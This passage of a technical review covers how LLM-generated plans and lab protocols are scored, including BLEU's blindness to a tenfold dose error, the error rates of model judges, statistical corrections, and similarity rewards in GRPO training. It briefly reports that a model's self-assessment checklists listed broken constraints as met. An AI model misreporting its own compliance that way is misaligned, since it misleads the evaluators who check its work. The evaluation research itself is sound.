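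The functions have names and arguments but no preconditions or effects, so the program cannot check whether a different order would also work. In one published example, the reference for purifying DNA with ethanol has eight calls. The generated version has the same eight in the same order, plus four that wash the DNA, a common part of this procedure. Its edit distance is 4/8, or 0.50, which is worse than GPT-4's average.

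BioPlanner falls back on BLEU and the cosine similarity of embeddings to score the values of arguments, such as doses and temperatures. GPT-4's values averaged 0.12 on BLEU and 0.83 on cosine similarity. Neither score measures how many doses were correct, though the BLEU score could be read as showing that nearly all the values were wrong, and the cosine similarity that most were right.

### A tenfold error in the dose

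The DNA example also seems to contain a serious mistake in a concentration. The reference adds a tenth of a volume of 3 M (three moles per litre) sodium acetate, while the generated version adds the same volume of "0.3 M Sodium Acetate or 0.2 M NaCl". Those are typical concentrations after mixing, so the model probably gave the final concentration instead of the stock solution's. Anyone who followed the instruction literally would add only a tenth of the sodium acetate needed.

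To see what an overlap score does with such an error, take this 40-word version of the protocol as the reference:

> add 0.1 volumes of 3 M sodium acetate then add 2 volumes of ethanol mix and freeze overnight spin at full speed for 30 minutes at 4 degrees pour off the liquid dry the pellet and dissolve it in buffer

Changing "3 M" to "0.3 M" replaces one word and makes the concentration ten times lower. The precisions for 1-grams to 4-grams are 39/40, 37/39, 35/38 and 33/37, so BLEU-4 is 0.93. Changing "3 M" to "3000 mM" replaces two words but leaves the concentration the same, because 1 M is 1000 mM. BLEU-4 is then 0.91, which is lower than the score for the tenfold error.

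A comparison of quantities converts both values to the same unit and divides one by the other:

| Change | BLEU-4 | Generated ÷ reference | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 M → 0.3 M | 0.93 | 0.1 | no |
| 3 M → 3000 mM | 0.91 | 1.0 | yes |

The tolerance has to come from the experiment. The generated protocol uses 2.5 volumes of ethanol and the reference uses 2, a 25% difference that would fail a 10% tolerance. But the original protocol allows 2 to 3 volumes, and GPT-4 dropped the upper limit when it translated the text. The reference should therefore record the permitted range wherever there is one.

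### Fixed lists of actions

BioPlanner's lists of functions differ between protocols, so the same operation may be called Mix in one and MixSubstance in another. In a test where models chose from the functions of several protocols, they were marked down for picking the wrong name. *ProtoAct* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single list of 30 actions, each with required parameters. For a robot to aspirate, for example, a plan must specify which liquid to draw up and how much, such as 6 mL of culture medium.

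The team translated 22 cell-culture protocols by hand and tested seven models on 20 of them. They scored the choice of actions, the parameters and the order separately. GPT-5.3 did best on actions, with an F1 of 0.95, and on order, with an edit distance of 0.09. Qwen3-Max did best on parameter values, with a BLEU score of 0.87 against 0.85 for GPT-5.3. These gaps are small compared with the variation between protocols, and BLEU can still miss a wrong dose. The models were translating existing protocols, so the scores measure how well they parse a plan rather than how well they write one.

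ProtoAct adds a judge for faults that these scores miss. GPT-5.3 reads the original protocol, its translation and the translation rules, then rates the translation from 1 to 5 for validity and executability. In a published example that scored 3, the judge found that one step both set and started the centrifuge, which should be two steps, and that the robot would count cells after removing the liquid, without adding fresh medium to suspend them in. A single grade doesn't show that the first fault is a matter of format while the second could ruin the count.

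*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and produces code for laboratory machines. It reduces a protocol to 26 types of action, assigns each group of actions to a suitable device or a person, and checks the code against the limits of the device and its supplies. An instruction to add 100 µL of dye to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers, so a program can calculate that the protocol needs 1.7 mL.

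Li and colleagues warn that valid code can carry out an invalid experiment, for example if the protocol says to incubate at 4 °C instead of 37 °C. Their system therefore checks the protocol for defects before translating it into code. If the text says only "an appropriate amount of buffer" and nothing else determines the amount, the system leaves it for a person to decide.

### How far people agree

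People can judge plans that no formal list of actions covers, but they don't always agree. For *TripScore* (2025), three travel professionals, each with at least two years' experience, compared pairs of travel plans. Any two agreed 72% of the time on average, and all three agreed in 59% of cases.

Raters should find it easier to answer questions about specific constraints than to say which plan is better, but they can still differ widely in strictness. In a 2026 study by Garvin Kruthof, three people checked the same 55 research proposals against lists of constraints and reported 31, 46 and 86 violations. An evaluator who relied on only one of them could have reported nearly three times as many violations with the strictest rater as with the most lenient.

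Taking the majority or middle answer from three raters reduces this problem, but it does not remove errors that all the raters share. For example, raters who only read the plan, as PlaSma's did, may all overlook a precondition.

### How often model judges are wrong

A model judge can reject valid plans and accept invalid ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show which error is more common, so an evaluator needs the rate of each.

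Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested judges on plans whose validity was already known. They either asked the model directly whether a plan was valid or had it translate the task and plan into a formal model, which a conventional program then checked. These error rates follow from the precision and recall they report. The first two columns leave out plans without a verdict:

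| Judge and method | Valid plans rejected | Invalid plans accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 32% | 2.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, with translation | 54% | 40% | 35% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5, with translation | 6.7% | 0.7% | 6.9% |

Translation made both models less accurate, and a formal check is reliable only if the translation is correct. A formal check does let people inspect the formal model and find mistakes in the translation. GPT-5's direct verdicts were nearly perfect, but this was a best case because the task descriptions stated the preconditions and effects of every action, which everyday requests rarely do.

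Judges make more mistakes on household plans. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) compared the error reports of four judges with human labels of the errors in such plans. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always right when it reported an error, but it missed 32–38% of the errors. o4-mini missed only 10–15%, but 9–20% of its reports were false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 would be the better choice if every report triggered an expensive repair, and o4-mini would be better if a missed error could hurt someone.

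*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) suggests that judges can be far too lenient about constraints. Kruthof asked seven models to write research proposals and, in most conditions, to develop them over several turns. Each brief had five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget or a minimum number of participants. The task was ideation rather than planning, but the judge, like a judge of plans, had to read a text and decide whether it respected a list of constraints.

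People and a model judge both labelled 486 constraints as satisfied, stretched or violated. Stretched means that the proposal met the constraint only barely or ambiguously:

| | Human raters | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | 27 | 0 |
| Stretched | 34 | 26 |
| Not satisfied, total | 61 (12.6%) | 26 (5.3%) |

The judge marked 21 of the 27 violated constraints as satisfied. In a separate comparison of whole proposals, it gave low scores to only 5 of the 30 proposals in which people found a violation, and to 2 of the 79 without one.

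Part of the gap may come from a checklist that the judge saw and the human raters did not. The model usually ended its proposals with a checklist assessing its own work, which Kruthof removed only for the human raters. In a sample of constraints that the judge did mark as broken, the checklists mentioned 229 and listed 223 of them as met, so they could easily mislead a judge. An evaluator should remove such claims before judging a plan.

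Scores also depend on which model is the judge and how its instructions are worded. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower than Claude Opus 4.6. With the usual prompt, 9% of the proposals that did not fully respect their constraints received a score that meant a clear violation. With a prompt that told the judge to be sceptical, 87% did, although that test covered only five of the seven models. Changing the prompt halfway through a comparison could therefore affect the result more than changing the planner.

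A judge may also be unable to solve the task itself. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) warns that such a judge may not recognise a wrong solution. The danger is greatest when the judge must decide whether a plan would work. When Liu and colleagues compared AdaPlanBench's judges with people, exact agreement was lowest on physical plausibility and effectiveness.

### A procedure for using a model judge

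Some constraints don't need a model judge. Qi and colleagues use fixed rules throughout TREK because a model judge cannot certify that a plan is executable. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), another test of travel planning, uses nine rules to decide whether a plan is valid and a model judge to rate the quality of the conversation that produced it.

Rule-based checks can fail too, usually because the program misreads the text. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) used a model judge to recheck a sample of near misses that a program had marked as failures. People confirmed several faults in the program, including one that made it read the first marked answer in a response instead of the last. That fault alone affected more than 7,500 results.

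For the remaining constraints, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. **Ask one question per constraint.** *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of changes to laboratory protocols, shows its judge each criterion separately so that each score reflects only that criterion. A single question about overall quality lets good writing make up for a forbidden ingredient.
2. **Show the judge the list of resources,** including what is broken or forbidden. Otherwise the judge may assume that a kitchen has a working kettle.
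3. **Ask for the offending step word for word.** The judge in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) has to quote the text where it can and return an empty answer where there is nothing relevant. A program can then confirm that the quoted step is in the plan.
4. **Have people label a sample** without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include plans that the judge passed, or it cannot reveal missed violations.
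5. **Report agreement as a table of all four outcomes:** violations found, violations missed, false alarms and sound plans passed.
6. **Correct the violation rate** for the judge's known errors.

For the tea task, the question about availability could read:

> Available: saucepan, stove, water, cup. Broken: kettle. Does any step use something that is not available? Answer yes, no or cannot tell. If yes, copy the step exactly.

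If a reference plan is also shown, the instructions should say that a different method is not a fault. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic errors, allowing a plan to depart from the reference as long as it is feasible and meets the constraints.

The table in step 5 is necessary because a useless judge can still have a high percentage of agreement with people. If 5 of 100 plans contain a violation, a judge that passes every plan agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, would be 0. Kruthof found a milder version of this problem when comparing the judge with a program that checked numerical constraints. The two agreed on 96.3% of cases, but kappa was only 0.16.

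Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that people agreed with a model judge's final verdict in 43 of 50 cases (86%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%.

### Correcting the violation rate

Suppose a share v of plans really contain a violation. The judge flags a share s of these, its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a share a of the sound plans, its false-alarm rate. The share of all plans that it flags is then:

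f = s × v + a × (1 − v)

Solving for v gives the corrected violation rate:

v = (f − a) / (s − a)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a method from 1978 that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model judges. The numbers below are invented. People have labelled 300 plans from earlier planners, and the judge has assessed the same plans:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
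|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a violation | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| No violation | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The sensitivity is 70/100, or 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 10/200, or 5%. The judge now flags 180 of 1,000 plans from a new planner, or 18%. The corrected rate is:

v = (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.20

About 200 of the 1,000 plans therefore contain a violation. We would expect the judge to flag 140 of these and, wrongly, 40 of the 800 sound plans, which adds up to the 180 it did flag.

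The estimate is uncertain because both the 300 labelled plans and the 1,000 new ones are samples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of peer review. It estimated the uncertainty by random redrawing, as in the substitution test, but redrew the judge's error rates as well as the data. In the invented example, the middle 95% of results would run from roughly 14% to 26%.

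The correction works badly if the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when s − a is small. For whole proposals in the ideation study, s was 16.7% and a was 2.5%, a difference of about 14 percentage points, so one extra flagged proposal in 100 would raise the corrected rate by seven points. If the judge flags a smaller share of plans than its false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative result, which an evaluator should report as zero along with the range of uncertainty.

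It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new plans as on the labelled ones. This may fail if the new planner writes longer plans or breaks different constraints. The safest remedy is to label some of the new plans as well, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++ that combines such labels with the judge's verdicts:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (flagged share of the other plans − flagged share of the labelled plans)

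Suppose people find violations in 22% of 100 new plans, while the judge flags 20% of those 100 and 18% of the remaining plans. If the weight λ is 0.5, the corrected rate is 22% + 0.5 × (18% − 20%), or 21%. In practice, a program sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts don't help predict the human ones, λ should be close to 0, and the corrected rate is close to the human rate.

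Neither method shows which plans are faulty. In the example with 1,000 plans, the judge passes 820, and about 60 of those contain a violation. If the constraint is a nut allergy, someone still has to check every menu before anyone eats.

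## Training a model on a similarity score

When an evaluator only reports a similarity score, its faults mislead whoever reads the results. When a developer trains a model on the score, the faults also change the plans that the model writes. The usual method is reinforcement learning, and a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes several plans for the same task.
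2. A program gives each plan a score, called the reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each plan's reward.
4. Training makes plans with a positive result more likely and plans with a negative result less likely.

### The tea plans as a training group

Suppose the group consists of plan A, with the broken kettle, and plan B, with the saucepan, and the reward is ROUGE-L. The average is (0.92 + 0.45) / 2, or 0.685. Training then makes the broken-kettle plan more likely and the sound plan less likely. If any violation sets the reward to 0, the average falls to 0.225 and the directions reverse:

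| | ROUGE-L | Minus the average | ROUGE-L, or 0 for a violation | Minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.92 | +0.235 | 0 | −0.225 |
| Plan B | 0.45 | −0.235 | 0.45 | +0.225 |

The standard version of GRPO also divides each result by the group's standard deviation. With only two plans, training then favours the higher-scoring one equally strongly whether their rewards differ by 0.47 or by 0.01, so a slightly closer match in wording has as much effect as a much closer one.

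The rule only helps with violations that the program can detect. The plan that matches the reference but omits "turn on the stove" uses no unavailable resource, so a program that checks only resources would leave its ROUGE-L score at 0.92. Plan B would again be slightly below the average in a group of all three plans.

Developers could avoid similarity scores by giving valid plans a reward of 1 and all others 0, but a weak model rarely writes a valid plan. If it succeeds in one attempt out of 50, a group of eight plans contains no valid one about 85% of the time. Every plan then gets 0, none is above the average, and the model learns nothing from the group. A similarity reward can still score the better invalid plans above the worse ones.

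### Rewarding a shared run of actions

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, used a similarity score to help train a model on puzzle-like planning tasks such as Blocksworld, with 4,000 problems per puzzle and plans of 3 to 16 actions. In the reinforcement learning stage, any valid plan got a reward of 1. An invalid plan got partial credit based on the longest unbroken run of actions it shared with a reference plan.

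On longer problems, which needed 17 to 32 actions, reinforcement learning raised the share of valid plans from 34.8% to 41.5% and the share of executable plans from 42.3% to 51.3%. It did better than the other strategies the team tried, which included training the model to reason step by step and to correct its own mistakes.

On two puzzles absent from the training data, the share of valid plans rose from 0 to 12.5% after reinforcement learning. But without reinforcement learning, the model already solved 12.2% of these problems when it had three tries. Training may therefore have mostly made the model more likely to write plans it could already produce occasionally. On puzzles with misleading names for the objects and actions, the model solved none.

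The study also didn't test a reward of 1 for valid plans and 0 for all others, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from partial credit. Huang's team acknowledge that using a single reference biases the reward, though this affects only invalid plans, because every valid plan gets full marks. An invalid plan that is one action away from a solution other than the reference may get almost no credit.

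### Why shared actions are safer than shared words

Plan B looks unlike the reference as text, but both contain the same five actions, from fill(saucepan) to pour(saucepan, cup). Plan A shares only switch_on(stove) with the reference, because its other four actions name the kettle. If the reward is the longest shared run of actions divided by the number of actions, plan A gets 1/5 and plan B gets 5/5, even without a check for violations.

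Shared actions are also better evidence that a plan works, provided they come at the start. If a plan and a valid reference begin in the same situation and share their first k actions, each of those actions has the same effect in both plans. All k actions can therefore be executed, and the goal can still be reached afterwards. Shared words don't guarantee this. The argument fails if the reference is out of date.

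A shared run that starts later in the plan doesn't have this guarantee. If the third action of a ten-action plan is wrong and the others match the reference, the longest shared run is the last seven actions, so the plan gets most of its credit for steps that may never happen. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026), on training models to reason, avoids a similar problem. It splits a hard problem into smaller ones and counts correct answers only up to the first mistake, because rewarding later ones could teach the model a shortcut. Applied to the ten-action plan, this rule would credit two actions instead of seven.

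### BLEU as a reward for ordinary requests

Word overlap can still be a useful reward when requests are less exacting. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first compared BLEU with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. With five reference answers per request, BLEU agreed with people 74.2% of the time, slightly less often than models trained to predict human preferences. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched people's choices 65.1% of the time.

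They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 requests, mostly writing tasks, with BLEU as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same models with a learned reward model, with random rewards, and by simply imitating the reference answers for the same number of steps. These are the average scores on four tests of general helpfulness, which another language model graded:

| Starting model | Before | BLEU reward | Learned reward model | Imitation | Random reward |
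|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | not tested |

The BLEU reward clearly contributed to the models' gains, since random rewards did not produce the same gains. It worked nearly as well as the learned reward model and takes much less compute. But imitating the references did at least as well for two of the three models, so the references seem to matter more than how the models learn from them.

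Two team members who had not set up the comparison also judged 120 pairs of answers. The first rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as that of the model trained with the learned reward in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second judge preferred the learned-reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5%.

Chang and colleagues attribute BLEU's success partly to facts and formatting. In one example, a user asks for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer shares the figure 6.1 and the language headings with the reference, and gets a BLEU score of 0.18, against 0.10 for an answer with wrong figures. The matching words in that example are the important ones, whereas in plan A the two important words don't match and the 24 others outweigh them.

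The choice of reference answers strongly affected the results. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, training on the dataset's own reference answers gave an average score of 45.3, while training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 34.6, barely more than no training. Gemini was a much stronger model, but its answers were far longer than usual, which probably made BLEU a poor guide to quality.

None of this shows that BLEU is a suitable reward for plans with constraints. The study did not check whether any plan was executable or broke a rule. Planning requests made up only 257 of about 18,200 examples in its wider comparison with human choices, and even for those, the study measured which answer people preferred. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can look very different.

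Wang and colleagues give a more direct warning. They compared guessed instructions with the real ones by counting shared words, and used this to choose among four answers. The method picked the right answer 59.6% of the time when the main fault was straying off topic, but only 23.3% of the time when the task was to follow precise instructions. Random guessing would score 25%. Asking the same small models to judge the answers directly worked even worse, so precise instructions are hard for other methods too. This weakness matters for plans because a constraint is a precise instruction, and a plan that breaks one is usually still on topic.

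### Thoth: a reward for laboratory protocols

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism*, trained a model called Thoth to write biology protocols. It writes each step twice: as a structured entry with an action, its objects and its parameters (such as temperature), and as an ordinary sentence. If the format is wrong or the two versions disagree, the reward is 0. Otherwise:

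reward = step count × (order + content)

- **Step count** is 1 if the protocol has as many steps as the reference, and falls as the difference grows. If the difference is d and M is 60% of the reference's step count, rounded down, the value is cos(πd / 2M), or 0 once d reaches M. Very wordy steps also lower it.
- **Order** is 1 if the two series of actions are identical or if deleting steps from one gives the other. In all other cases it is 0.
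- **Content** is an average over the matched actions. Each earns up to 1 for naming the same objects and up to 0.5 for the same parameters, with a deduction if the step is far from its place in the reference.

The highest possible reward is therefore 1 × (1 + 1.5), or 2.5.

To test the design, the team removed parts of the reward and also tried a plain similarity reward made of BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The results, in percent, are for protocol questions that they had kept for testing:

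| Reward | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Identical order of actions | Same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 43.62 | 50.02 | 25.50 | 53.00 |
| BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore only | 45.52 | 50.12 | 21.50 | 44.50 |
| Full reward without order | 37.26 | 45.35 | 12.83 | 33.33 |
| Full reward without the step-count comparison | 43.09 | 37.28 | 6.83 | 10.00 |

Training on plain similarity gave the highest BLEU and ROUGE-L scores, but fewer protocols had the right actions in the right order. The last row is stronger evidence against relying on BLEU. Removing the comparison of step counts cut the share of protocols with the right number of steps from 53% to 10% but lowered BLEU by only about half a point.

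The full reward had an advantage in this comparison because the last two columns measure almost the same things it rewards. Sun and colleagues call these measures "executability", but they all compare the protocol with a reference. Nobody carried out or simulated the protocols, so the results show that Thoth learned to match the structure of the references more closely, which is weaker evidence than working experiments would be.

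### What Thoth's reward can miss

The tea task shows which faults such a reward would punish. Assume that every plan passes the format checks and uses the same names for actions, that each step's object is whatever it acts on directly, and that "kettle" earns no credit for resembling "saucepan":

| Plan | Valid? | Reward (maximum 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B | yes | 2.50 |
| Reference, plus milk at the end for someone with a milk allergy | no | 2.17 |
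| Reference without "turn on the stove" | no | 2.11 |
| Plan A, with the broken kettle | no | 1.90 |
| Reference, but turning on the stove before putting the saucepan on it | yes | 1.47 |
| Reference, but pouring before the water boils | no | 1.47 |

Plan B now gets full marks, a large improvement over ROUGE-L. But the valid plan with the harmless swap scores lower than three of the invalid plans. If a training group contained only that valid plan and the plan with the stove off, the valid plan would score 0.32 below the group average, and the model would learn to avoid it.

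The order rule causes much of this. It allows missing and extra steps because researchers sometimes skip or repeat a step, but it counts every change of order as an error. The content part scores only matched actions, so the milk lowers the reward only by making the plan one step too long.

A wrong dose lowers the score even less. In a ten-step protocol that otherwise matches the reference, a mistake in one step's parameters loses at most 0.5 of that step's 1.5 points. The whole protocol still scores at least 2.45 out of 2.5, or 98%, even if the dose is ten times too high.

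Some of Thoth's test questions are about missing equipment, such as one that asks how to adapt a soil test when the usual 1,800 ml water vessel is unavailable. The reference answer has four steps: measure the water, transfer it to an alternative container, suspend a basket in it and reset the balance to zero. If the container counts as a parameter of the transfer, a protocol that used the missing vessel but matched the reference in everything else would still get at least 95% of the maximum reward. In the reward, the constraint is only one detail among many, although the question is about how to meet it.

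On laboratory safety questions, Thoth had the highest BLEU score of the models compared, but most of the others followed the reference's order of actions more closely. Sun's team acknowledge that their measures don't capture how one step depends on another.

The design already sets the whole reward to 0 when the format is wrong. A developer could add a similar check for unavailable and forbidden resources, which would lower the rewards for the plans with the kettle and the milk from 1.90 and 2.17 to 0. To catch the stove that nobody turned on, the training program would also have to simulate the plan.
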